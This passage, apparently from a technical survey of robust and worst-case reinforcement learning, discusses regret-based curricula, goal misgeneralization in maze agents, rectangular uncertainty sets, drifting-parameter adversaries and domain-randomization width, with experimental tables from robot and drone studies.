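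The ReMiDi algorithm approximates the staged objective. It keeps a sequence of task buffers and rejects any new task that the agent could not tell apart from one in an earlier buffer. One test was a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The game sometimes shows the agent the answer and sometimes hides it, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large when the answer is hidden. The agent then has to guess, which gives an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is never above 2. Ordinary regret training produced an agent that guessed roughly at random even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent was right every time the answer was visible and did no worse than the other agent when it was hidden.

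In another test, simulated robots had to walk forward in some tasks and guess an unobservable correct action in others, for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. These are the average returns for walking after training, over ten runs:

| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

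Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain large unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on all the tasks in a benchmark. ReMiDi also requires information about which histories each task can produce, which is easy to get in a small simulator but may be impractical to get elsewhere.

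Other methods score tasks differently. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds a measure of novelty to regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes a popular alternative to regret called learnability, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the task's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for tasks the agent always fails or always solves. This excludes impossible tasks without needing to know the best possible return. Training can still stagnate, though, because an agent that tosses a coin in the T-shaped corridor succeeds half the time, which gives that task the highest possible score of 0.25.

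### Training tasks that fit more than one goal

Rare tasks can also matter because they may be the only ones that show whether the agent has learned the intended goal. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Such mazes are ambiguous because a mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as one that looks for cheese, so only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two. If the mouse navigates those mazes well but still heads for the corner, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

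Their first theorem shows how average-return training permits this. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average. If revealing mazes make up no more than a share ε of the training distribution, a policy that always pursues the corner can meet this condition. With ε = 0.01 and one revealing maze in a thousand, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Training may therefore end with such a policy, but the theorem does not show that it will.

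Minimax regret rules it out. The mouse sees the entire maze, so a policy can achieve zero regret in every task. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every task, and its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of mazes, including one where every maze is revealing.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of revealing tasks. Domain randomization, which here means drawing tasks from a fixed distribution and maximising average return, needed a share of about 10 per cent in two of the worlds and 1 per cent in the third to generalise correctly. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1 per cent. The strongest combination calculated regret with an exact solver and used an adversary called ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of the tasks in its buffer. It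 generalised correctly in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one task in 100,000.

Designers rarely have an exact solver, so they usually have to estimate regret. In one of the two worlds where domain randomization needed about 10 per cent, the mouse collects keys to open chests. In that world, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the best return seen so far. Chests are scarce in the revealing tasks, so the mouse seldom gets a high return by chance, and the best return seen is probably lower than the best possible return.

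The adversary also needs a way to reach revealing tasks. When the initial share of these tasks was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward in revealing tasks is correct, which is hard to ensure for cases the designer did not foresee.

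The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents, most on two goals in succession, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Their training did not use regret, but if a mouse learns to run to the corner before the adversary finds many revealing mazes, some of its preference for the corner might persist too.

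The guarantee weakens when the task is hidden. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the average return can then fall short of the best by ε plus a gap, which is the minimax regret over all tasks minus the lowest average regret achievable on the tasks the agent actually meets. In the example with the fork, the minimax regret is 10. If the car meets only junctions, and nine in ten drivers are courteous, edging forward achieves the lowest average regret, which is 2. The gap is therefore 8, and a car that always waits still meets the guarantee, even though it averages 6.1 points less than one that edges forward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest solving this with a staged refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, but they did not test it because their experiments used only fully visible mazes.

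## Deciding how freely the task may change during an episode

In the examples so far, the car meets one driver and the arm carries one peg, and neither changes during the episode. Much of the theory of worst-case training instead assumes an adversary can change the task at every step, because this makes the worst case easy to compute. This assumption also makes the agent more cautious, since the agent prepares for sequences of events that no single task could produce.

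### The robust Bellman update

The usual way to solve a known MDP is to compute a value $v(s)$ for each state, which is the best expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman update improves a guess at these values by looking one step ahead. Its robust version, which goes back to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, adds a minimum over the uncertainty set $U$:

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{P \in U} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_n(s') \,\big].$$

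In each state, the agent chooses its action probabilities, and the adversary then picks the transition probabilities that are worst for the agent. Grand-Clément shows that each round of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the initial error remains after 44 rounds.

The update takes the minimum separately in each state, so the worst dynamics for one state may come from a different task than the worst dynamics for another. If the set is rectangular, it contains every such combination, and the update converges to the worst case over that set. Otherwise the update still converges, but to the worst case over a larger set that includes all the combinations.

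*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) uses a pendulum of unknown mass and rod length to illustrate the problem. A rectangular set lets the adversary pick a new mass and length at each step, unrelated to the previous ones, although a real pendulum's mass and length stay fixed. Most robust methods based on neural networks use a shared list of physical parameters, but they also let the adversary choose new values at every step.

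Some invented numbers show how this leads to caution. Suppose the agent can swing the pendulum up and then hold it upright against gusts of wind, for a reward of 1 if both stages succeed. A heavy pendulum is harder to swing up, and a light one is harder to hold. These are the chances of success:

| | Light | Heavy | Redrawn at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
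| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The agent can also leave the pendulum hanging, for a guaranteed reward of 0.4. Swinging it up is better whether the pendulum is heavy or light. The robust update nevertheless ranks leaving it hanging higher, because it calculates the value of swinging up as if the pendulum were heavy on the way up and light at the top. The error grows with the length of the episode. Over five consecutive pairs of such stages, a real pendulum would succeed 19 times as often as the update predicts.

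### What memory is worth against a changing task

An adversary that can change the task also makes learning about it pointless. In the two-task example with a good and a bad state, an agent facing a fixed task guarantees 4.29 at γ = 0.9 by choosing between its two actions with a single coin toss and then sticking with whichever worked. If the adversary can swap the two actions later, it does so right after the first visit, and the same policy earns only 0.45.

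| What the adversary may do | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Choose one task and keep it | 4.29 |
| Choose again at every visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| Choose again at every visit, after seeing the action | 0 |

The 2.37 comes from tossing a coin at every visit, which requires no memory. Grand-Clément proves that some memoryless policy is always optimal if the adversary can choose again after seeing the current state. The adversary's past choices don't limit what it may do next. In the junction example, this model allows a driver who has just slowed down to turn aggressive a moment later, so the car gains nothing by watching.

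Even when the task is fixed, memory can lose its value if the designer adds blends of the tasks to the set. In an equal blend of the two tasks above, each action leads to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn and every policy earns 2.37. Much of the theory requires a convex set, which contains all such blends. A designer who believes that exactly two tasks are possible should therefore be wary of methods that add blends of them.

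The distinction also affects how to evaluate a policy that uses memory. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a four-step example in which the agent can reach a state by two routes and its later actions depend on which one it took. The adversary controls one uncertain transition out of that state. It can do more damage if it can lower the probability after one route and raise it after the other than if it must use the same probability after both. Against the more flexible adversary, the policy violates a constraint on a second kind of reward. For policies that use only the current state, both adversaries give the same worst case. Testing an agent with memory against a changing task can therefore understate what it guarantees when the task is fixed.

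An adversary that changes the task without seeing the current state falls in between. In a small example from Grand-Clément, the best policy that can change over time guarantees 0.3125, while the best policy that always acts the same way in a given state guarantees 0.30.

When the task is fixed and the set of possible tasks is unrestricted, the best robust policy generally depends on the history. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies this case for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Because such an agent may keep changing its behaviour, its average reward may never converge, so the paper defines an upper and a lower value for each problem.

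### Three kinds of rectangularity

Rectangularity comes in several strengths, which differ in what the adversary can vary independently:

- State-action rectangularity, or sa-rectangularity: the adversary picks the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, so $U = \prod_{s,a} U_{s,a}$.
- State-wise rectangularity, or s-rectangularity: it picks separately for each state, but the choices for different actions in one state may depend on each other, so $U = \prod_s U_s$.
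- Factor rectangularity, or r-rectangularity: all transition probabilities are mixtures of $r$ shared distributions, called factors, and the adversary picks each factor separately:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s'), \qquad w_i \in W_i.$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and add up to one. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain state-action and state-wise rectangularity by what the adversary sees. With state-action rectangularity it can react to the agent's action, while with state-wise rectangularity it must commit before the agent acts. State-wise sets therefore generally give less cautious policies. In the two-task example above, they raise the guarantee from 0 to 2.37. However, the best policy for a state-wise set may have to act at random, as the coin-tossing policy does.

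Factor rectangularity connects what happens in different states. Suppose a delivery van's delays follow either a dry-weather or a wet-weather pattern, with known odds that differ from street to street. The adversary can make the wet-weather pattern worse, but it must then be equally bad on every street. A state-wise adversary could choose a different wet-weather pattern for each street.

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, gave an efficient algorithm for the factor-based model and proved that at least one optimal policy is memoryless and deterministic. In their two numerical examples, the factor-based policy had a better worst case than the state-wise policy and also earned more reward when the estimated transition probabilities were correct. But neither model contains the other, so a factor set isn't necessarily less cautious than a state-wise one.

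The algorithm also depends on how the designer writes the rewards. If a reward depends only on the state and action, the adversary's worst choice of $w_i$ is the one that leads to the least valuable next states, and it is the same in every state. If the reward also depends on the next state, the worst $w_i$ can differ between states, and no single choice of the shared factor is then worst for all of them. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and one factor. At γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that makes one observation and then acts on what it saw guarantees −2.66. In this version, even computing the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.

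### The computational cost of a fixed task

A set with no rectangularity can describe a hidden task that stays fixed, but the general problem is NP-hard too. One proof Grand-Clément presents uses a problem in which only the starting state gives a reward and the constraints tie the states together. The adversary does best by leading the agent through all the other states before returning it to the start. Deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be NP-hard.

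With a short list of tasks, evaluating a policy is easy, because a program can compute its return in each task and take the lowest. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard, even with two tasks. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that for finite lists of tasks it can be NP-hard to find even a roughly optimal memoryless policy. The result holds for any allowed error below $0.5\,\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.9 that is about 3.6, on a scale where the total cost of a policy runs from 0 to 10. The paper also shows that state-action rectangularity doesn't remove the difficulty if the adversary can also choose among several cost functions, which matters when hidden tasks differ in their rewards.

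The options compare as follows:

| What the adversary chooses | Effect on caution | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics for each state and action | Most cautious | Polynomial time |
| Dynamics for each state | Less cautious in general | Polynomial time, but the policy may have to randomise |
| Shared factors | Less cautious when states share causes | Polynomial time if rewards depend only on state and action |
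| One task from a list, for the whole episode | No caution about mid-episode changes | NP-hard |

"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of states and actions. A walking robot has continuous states and actions, so its designers have to use neural networks and approximate training whichever row they choose. Their practical question is how much freedom to give the adversary during training.

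### Limiting how fast the task can drift

Zouitine and colleagues propose a compromise between a fixed task and one that changes freely. They describe the task by a vector $\psi$ of physical parameters, such as mass and rod length, and let the adversary change it by at most $L$ per step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L.$$

With $L = 0$ the task is fixed, and with a very large $L$ the adversary can choose a new one at every step. Values in between suit tasks that change gradually, as when a rod wears down or traffic builds up over the day.

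If the agent can see $\psi$, a version of the robust update works without rectangularity:

$$v_{n+1}(s,\psi) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\|b\| \le L} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v_n(s', \psi + b) \,\big],$$

where the next state $s'$ follows the dynamics with parameters $\psi + b$. The parameters are now part of the state, so each choice by the adversary restricts its later ones. The cost is a much larger problem. If a table allowed ten values for each of three parameters, it would need 1,000 times as many entries.

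An agent that cannot see $\psi$ loses these guarantees, so the updates may not converge and there may be no optimal memoryless policy. Zouitine and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the worst-case return can change in this case, but it is weak. Their experiments use γ = 0.99. At that value, if the transition probabilities shift by 0.001 per step, the bound allows the return to change by 9.9 per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so after eleven steps the bound no longer limits how much the return can change.

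They test three variants that differ in what the agent sees:

- Oracle-TC sees the current state and the true parameters.
- Stacked-TC sees the current state, the previous state and the previous action, from which it may be able to infer something about the parameters.
- Vanilla TC sees only the current state.

Each variant adds the drift limit to RARL or M2TD3, two existing methods that train an agent against an adversary. Both normally let the adversary change the parameters freely.

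### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments used five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with three uncertain parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. During training $L$ was 0.001, so the adversary needed at least 1,000 steps, the usual length of an episode in these simulations, to move a parameter across its whole range. Each method trained for 5 million steps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the result of TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained only on the default parameters, and 1 is the result of M2TD3.

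In the static tests, each agent ran five episodes in each of 1,000 fixed tasks spread over a grid of parameter values. In the drifting test, a new adversary trained for 5 million steps against each finished agent, with the same limit of 0.001.

| Method | Static average | Static worst case | Drifting worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.0 ± 0.68 | 0.0 ± 0.60 | 0.0 ± 0.63 |
| RARL | −0.30 ± 0.71 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.08 ± 0.37 |
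| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 0.59 | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.58 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 ± 0.72 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.47 ± 0.54 |
| Vanilla TC with RARL | 1.53 ± 0.64 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.46 ± 0.60 |
| Vanilla TC with M2TD3 | 2.91 ± 0.73 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.90 ± 0.40 |
| Stacked-TC with M2TD3 | 2.23 ± 0.63 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.10 ± 0.55 |
| Oracle-TC with M2TD3 | 3.12 ± 0.45 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.07 ± 0.81 |

Training against a freely changing task can greatly lower the static average score. M2TD3 scores well below domain randomization, which doesn't use an adversary. RARL does worse on average than TD3, which had no robustness training, and gains little protection. Limiting the drift nearly triples M2TD3's average score. The vanilla agent has no more information than the M2TD3 agent, so this gain cannot come from inferring the task.

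The limit on drift may not be the whole explanation, however, because Zouitine and colleagues also simplified M2TD3's adversary, replacing several candidate worst cases with a single network. The results with RARL are also less impressive. The limit recovers most of the performance lost to RARL's adversary, but the resulting agent is no better on average than one trained with domain randomization.

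The worst-case scores are much harder to interpret. The spreads in the table are averages of the five robots' spreads, and most of each average comes from the humanoid. In the static worst case, the humanoid's spread is 3.32 for M2TD3 and 2.44 for vanilla TC. If these figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, the difference of 0.02 between the two methods has a standard error of about 0.27. Even M2TD3's lead of 0.48 over domain randomization has a standard error of about 0.34, so the experiment doesn't show that worst-case training protected the robots better than random variation did. The difference in average score between vanilla TC and M2TD3 is clearer, at 1.91 with a standard error of about 0.20.

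The worst-case results also differ clearly between robots, despite the near-tie overall. On the four-legged Ant, vanilla TC scores −0.06 ± 0.08 against M2TD3's 1.0 ± 0.27, so its worst case is no better than that of an agent without robustness training. On HalfCheetah, vanilla TC scores higher than M2TD3, 1.49 to 1.0. A designer who needs a guarantee for one robot therefore cannot rely on the overall score of 1.02.

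Extra information had mixed effects. Stacked-TC does worse than vanilla TC on average only because of the humanoid. Over the other four robots, its mean static average is 3.1, compared with 2.8. Seeing the parameters helped little when the adversary could change them freely, probably because the current mass is of little use to an agent that has learned to expect a different one at the next step. An M2TD3 agent that saw the parameters scored 1.39 in the drifting test, compared with 3.07 for Oracle-TC.

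Every method's score with drifting parameters is close to its average with static ones. An adversary this slow probably cannot move the parameters far from where they start in an episode, so the test may measure typical performance more than protection against the worst tasks. Zouitine and colleagues also let the parameters drift at random with $L = 0.1$, a hundred times the limit in training, and report that their agents still outperformed those trained with standard methods.

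Later theory shows that training can get stuck, which is another reason to be careful with worst-case scores. Roughly, methods like M2TD3 look for the current policy's worst task and then improve the policy on that task. Kitamura and colleagues study an idealised version that always finds the exact worst task. Several earlier papers, including one of Kitamura's own, had claimed that this procedure reaches a nearly optimal memoryless policy for practically any uncertainty set. The 2026 paper refutes this with an example that has three states, two actions and two tasks. Always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so training that starts there stays there. This can happen when two tasks are equally bad for the current policy and require opposite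 changes. A low worst-case score may therefore reflect a failure of training rather than the best guarantee the agent could have achieved.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the procedure works for state-action and factor rectangular sets, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The question is still open for state-wise sets. The procedure also works when each policy has only one worst task. A designer can ensure this for a convex set, even one that isn't rectangular, by penalising the adversary heavily enough for moving away from the estimated dynamics. But the policy is then optimal for the penalised problem, which may understate the true worst case. A convex set also again includes the blends of tasks that can make memory useless.

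## Setting how wide a range of tasks to train for

After deciding how freely the task may change, the designer must decide how far the possible tasks may differ. For example, a simulator could vary friction by 10 or 50 per cent around its measured value. If the range is too narrow, the real task may lie outside it, and the worst-case return then guarantees nothing about performance on that task. If the range is too wide, one policy has to suit tasks that require incompatible behaviour.

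Widening the uncertainty set can only lower the best worst-case return. Suppose a set $U'$ contains every task in $U$ and some others. For any policy, the minimum over $U'$ is no higher than the minimum over $U$, because the worst task in $U$ is also in $U'$. Since this holds for every policy, it holds for the best one:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in U'} J_m(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{m \in U} J_m(\pi).$$

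The designer can't choose the width of the task range by comparing worst-case scores from training, because the narrowest range would always score highest. But the average score can rise or fall as the range widens, because the added tasks may be easy or hard.

A wide range can still make a policy cautious when training maximises the average, particularly if the policy has no memory. Suppose a drone must choose its speed for a turn (the numbers are invented). It can make the turn at up to $10k$ metres per second, where $k$ is the strength of its motors relative to the nominal value, and it crashes at any higher speed. Its return is its speed if it makes the turn and 0 if it crashes. Training draws $k$ uniformly between $1-p$ and $1+p$, and the drone cannot observe it. At a speed of $10x$, with $x$ inside that range, the average return is

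$$10x \cdot \frac{1+p-x}{2p}.$$

For any $p$ up to one third, this is highest at $x = 1-p$, the fastest speed that is safe with the weakest motors.

| Range of $k$ | Best single speed | Turns completed | Average return | Average if the drone knew $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 9 | 100% | 9 | 10 |
| ±20% | 8 | 100% | 8 | 10 |
| ±30% | 7 | 100% | 7 | 10 |
| ±50% | 7.5 | 75% | 5.6 | 10 |

In the first three rows, maximising the average gives the same speed as maximising the worst case, even though there is no adversary. In the last row, slowing down for the weakest motors would lower the average more than crashing does, so the best policy crashes in a quarter of its turns. A drone with memory could estimate $k$ from how it responded to earlier commands, and would lose less from not being told $k$.

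### What width costs in robot experiments

*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) measured this cost on two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. The policies were memoryless neural networks that had to fly the drones through seven gates on a figure-eight track. Training randomly varied each physical parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The simulated rewards below come from 1,000 flights with each drone's measured parameters, and the real ones are averages of three 12-second flights.

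| Width | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 8.1 | 99.4 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 | 92.8 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 88.3 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 62.9 |

In simulation, each increase in width lowered the reward but made crashes rarer (from 2.0 to 0.1 per cent for the 5-inch drone). In real flight, the policies trained without variation failed after a few gates. A width of 10 per cent gave both drones their highest real-world reward, but the 5-inch drone passed more gates per flight at 20 per cent (48 or 49, compared with 46 or 47). The rewards at these two widths are so close that a different training run might reverse their order.

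In the same experiment, policies failed when the task was outside their training range. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of flights on the other, even at a width of 30 per cent, because the two drones' ranges did not overlap. Ferede and colleagues also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. It flew both, but its rewards in real flights were 15 to 17 per cent below those of the best specialised policies.

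The lack of memory may not explain all of the lost performance. Ferede and colleagues tried giving the general policy its past states, its past actions or even the true parameters, and none of these clearly improved it. A policy that sees the parameters can ignore them, so the best such policy is at least as good as the best without them. The result suggests that training did not find the best policy, and that a wide range may reduce performance partly by making learning harder.

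A much smaller range can also make a large difference. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum, either with fixed parameters or with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. The randomized policy scored lower than the fixed one during training (398 against 428), but higher on 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters (643 against 440). The standard deviations in the test were large, at 232 and 176, but if they describe variation between episodes, the difference of 203 has a standard error of only about 9, not counting differences between training runs. The training scores are a poor measure of how much performance is lost by training for robustness, because the two policies were practising on different tasks. Comparing the finished policies on the nominal quadrotor would be fairer, but the test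 covered only randomized ones.

In a third experiment, a wide range coincided with unstable training. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to suppress vibration in a vehicle powertrain with backlash, the small gap between parts that makes them knock together. They varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the size of the gap by up to 50 per cent. With randomization alone, learning curves differed considerably between five training runs. Their remedy was to let a conventional controller, designed for the nominal powertrain, supply the main command, while the policy added a limited correction. These are the average tracking errors, where lower is better:

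| Controller | Nominal model | Random parameters | Extreme parameters | Test bench, normal gap | Test bench, gap 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized policy alone | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The randomized policy beat the conventional controller only at the extremes of the range. The combination did best there and on the physical test bench, but was still worse than the conventional controller on the nominal model. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute the randomized policy's weak, conservative control partly to excessive randomization. But they did not train with a narrower range, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the range's width from the effects of a small network and only 500 training episodes. Friction missing from the simulator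 may also have hurt the policy on the test bench.

### Computing the whole trade-off

These experiments tried a few widths at most. In small problems, a designer can compute the whole trade-off between return under the best available estimate and return in the worst case. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to do this when the transition probabilities are known but the rewards are uncertain. Let $P(\pi)$ be the return of a policy under the estimated, or nominal, rewards $\hat r$, and let $R(\pi)$ be its lowest return over the uncertainty set. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same worst case has a higher nominal return. The efficient policies form the frontier, and the method finds them by solving

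$$\max_\pi \; \lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ only the nominal return counts, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the worst case does. Xu and Mannor prove that every efficient policy solves this problem for some $\lambda$, and that every solution with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient.

If the uncertainty set is rectangular and defined by linear inequalities, the problem becomes a linear program. The best value is then piecewise linear in $\lambda$, and a single solution stays optimal between each breakpoint and the next. The algorithm starts at $\lambda = 0$ and moves from breakpoint to breakpoint, so it covers infinitely many weights in finitely many steps. In theory the number of steps can grow exponentially, but the method usually works well in practice.

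With uncertain rewards, changing $\lambda$ is the same as changing the width of the set. A fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards, so

$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi) = \min_{r \in U} J\big(\pi;\, \lambda \hat r + (1-\lambda) r\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary worst case over a copy of $U$ shrunk towards the nominal rewards. For example, a weight of $\lambda = 0.8$ on a range of ±50 per cent gives the same objective as the ordinary worst case over ±10 per cent.

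Xu and Mannor apply the method to deciding when to replace a machine whose running costs become higher and more uncertain as it wears out. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst case of 29.28. The most robust policy raises the nominal cost by 12 per cent, to 18.76, and lowers the worst case by 12 per cent, to 25.68. The operator can also choose any compromise on the frontier between the two.

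The method doesn't extend easily to uncertain transitions. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent can reach a state where it chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal model but 4 in the worst case. If it took the route that always leads to this state, and the two models have equal weight, the gamble is better because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. If it took the route that leads there only in the worst case, the certain 5 is better because only the worst-case rewards matter. The best action therefore depends on how the agent arrived, and tracking whole histories quickly makes the computation intractable.

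### Taking the range from data

The frontier still depends on an initial set, which Xu and Mannor complain is "often based on some ad-hoc criterion". Data can provide a better basis. The designer could use a 95 per cent confidence region, which comes from a procedure that captures the true parameters in 95 per cent of repeated samples, or a Bayesian credible set, which contains 95 per cent of the designer's belief after seeing the data. With a credible set, the worst-case guarantee holds with at least 95 per cent probability, provided the prior and the model are right.

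The set may be much larger than this guarantee requires. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) works with percentile criteria, which set a target for the return itself. In a typical version, the designer looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that it will reach with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

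An invented delivery route through 40 streets shows the difference. Suppose the designer has studied past trips and now believes that the average time on each street follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute, independent of the other streets. The designer wants to add enough time to the estimate for the whole route to be 95 per cent sure that the true average is no longer than the estimate.

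| Method | Probability that the set contains all the true times | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 95% limit for each street | 13% | 66 |
| Separate limits that hold together with 95% probability | 95% | 121 |
| A joint limit on the sum of squared errors | 95% | 47 |
| The 95th percentile of the total time | No set needed | 10 |

Separate limits are so cautious because their worst case puts every street at its limit at once. In reality the errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3 minutes. The set in the first row probably does not contain the true times, yet it adds more than six times as much time as necessary. The guarantee holds whenever the set contains the true task, but it can also hold when the set does not. Separate limits remain common because they keep the set rectangular, which the joint limit does not.

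The designer can also use several nested sets with different confidence levels, as in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), instead of dividing tasks strictly into possible and impossible. For example, a parameter may lie in a narrow range with at least 50 per cent probability and in a wider one with certainty. If a policy's worst return is 8 in the narrow range and 2 in the wide one, its average return under the least favourable distribution is 5. Under mild conditions, this problem too reduces to a standard robust MDP.

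For robots, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends setting both the centre and the spread of randomization from a Bayesian estimate of the simulator's parameters. This estimate can also capture how the parameters depend on each other. Different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical motion, so the data may leave each parameter uncertain while ruling out most combinations. Randomizing each parameter independently would bring those combinations back. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons. For tasks that need precision, Lee advises measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing only around what remains uncertain.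 Lee's reason is that a policy trained on very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so move cautiously even on the nominal robot. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, but it fits the drone results.

Widening the range of training tasks doesn't help when the simulator lacks a mechanism that the real task involves. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical robot that fails to open an office drawer because the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch, and the simulated one has neither. Varying the simulated friction, however widely, wouldn't reproduce the problem. Engineers have to add the missing parts to the simulator, fit them to measured pulls on the real drawer, and randomize around the fitted values.

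### Avoiding a single fixed width

One alternative is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the agent improves. Automatic domain randomization extends each parameter's range when the policy reaches a set level of performance within the current one. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. According to *Physical AI*, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations in six of ten trials and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, in two of ten. The system also relied on sensors inside the cube, a conventional program that chose the rotations, and months of training, so these results do not show how much gradual widening helped. Lee adds that training should keep some of the earlier, easier cases, or the policy may forget them. Gradual widening makes a broad range easier to learn, but it does not make the tasks more compatible. In the invented example of the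 turning drone, a memoryless policy would still end up at 7 metres per second once the range reached ±30 per cent.

The other alternative is to train several policies for different widths and choose between them after deployment. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that get several episodes to adapt to each new task. Their method has three steps:

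1. Train one policy on the original task distribution.
2. Train further policies on increasingly large ambiguity sets. Each set contains all task distributions within some distance ε of the original, and each policy minimises its average regret under the worst of them.
3. At test time, try the policies on new tasks and use those with better results more often. The selection rule, Thompson sampling, eventually settles on the policy with the highest average return.

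Training for a wider set of tasks encourages these agents to explore more broadly rather than act more cautiously. However, an agent that searches everywhere takes longer to find a goal in a familiar place.

Ajay and colleagues analyse this cost in a simplified search problem. They derive a lower bound on the extra regret in some task distribution when a policy trained for a shift of $\varepsilon_2$ faces an actual shift of up to $\varepsilon_1$. If the training distribution almost never includes the unfamiliar goals, and these make up more than 80 per cent of all goals, the bound for the shifts used here is proportional to

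$$c + \frac{1}{c} - 2, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{1/\varepsilon_2 - 1}{1/\varepsilon_1 - 1}}.$$

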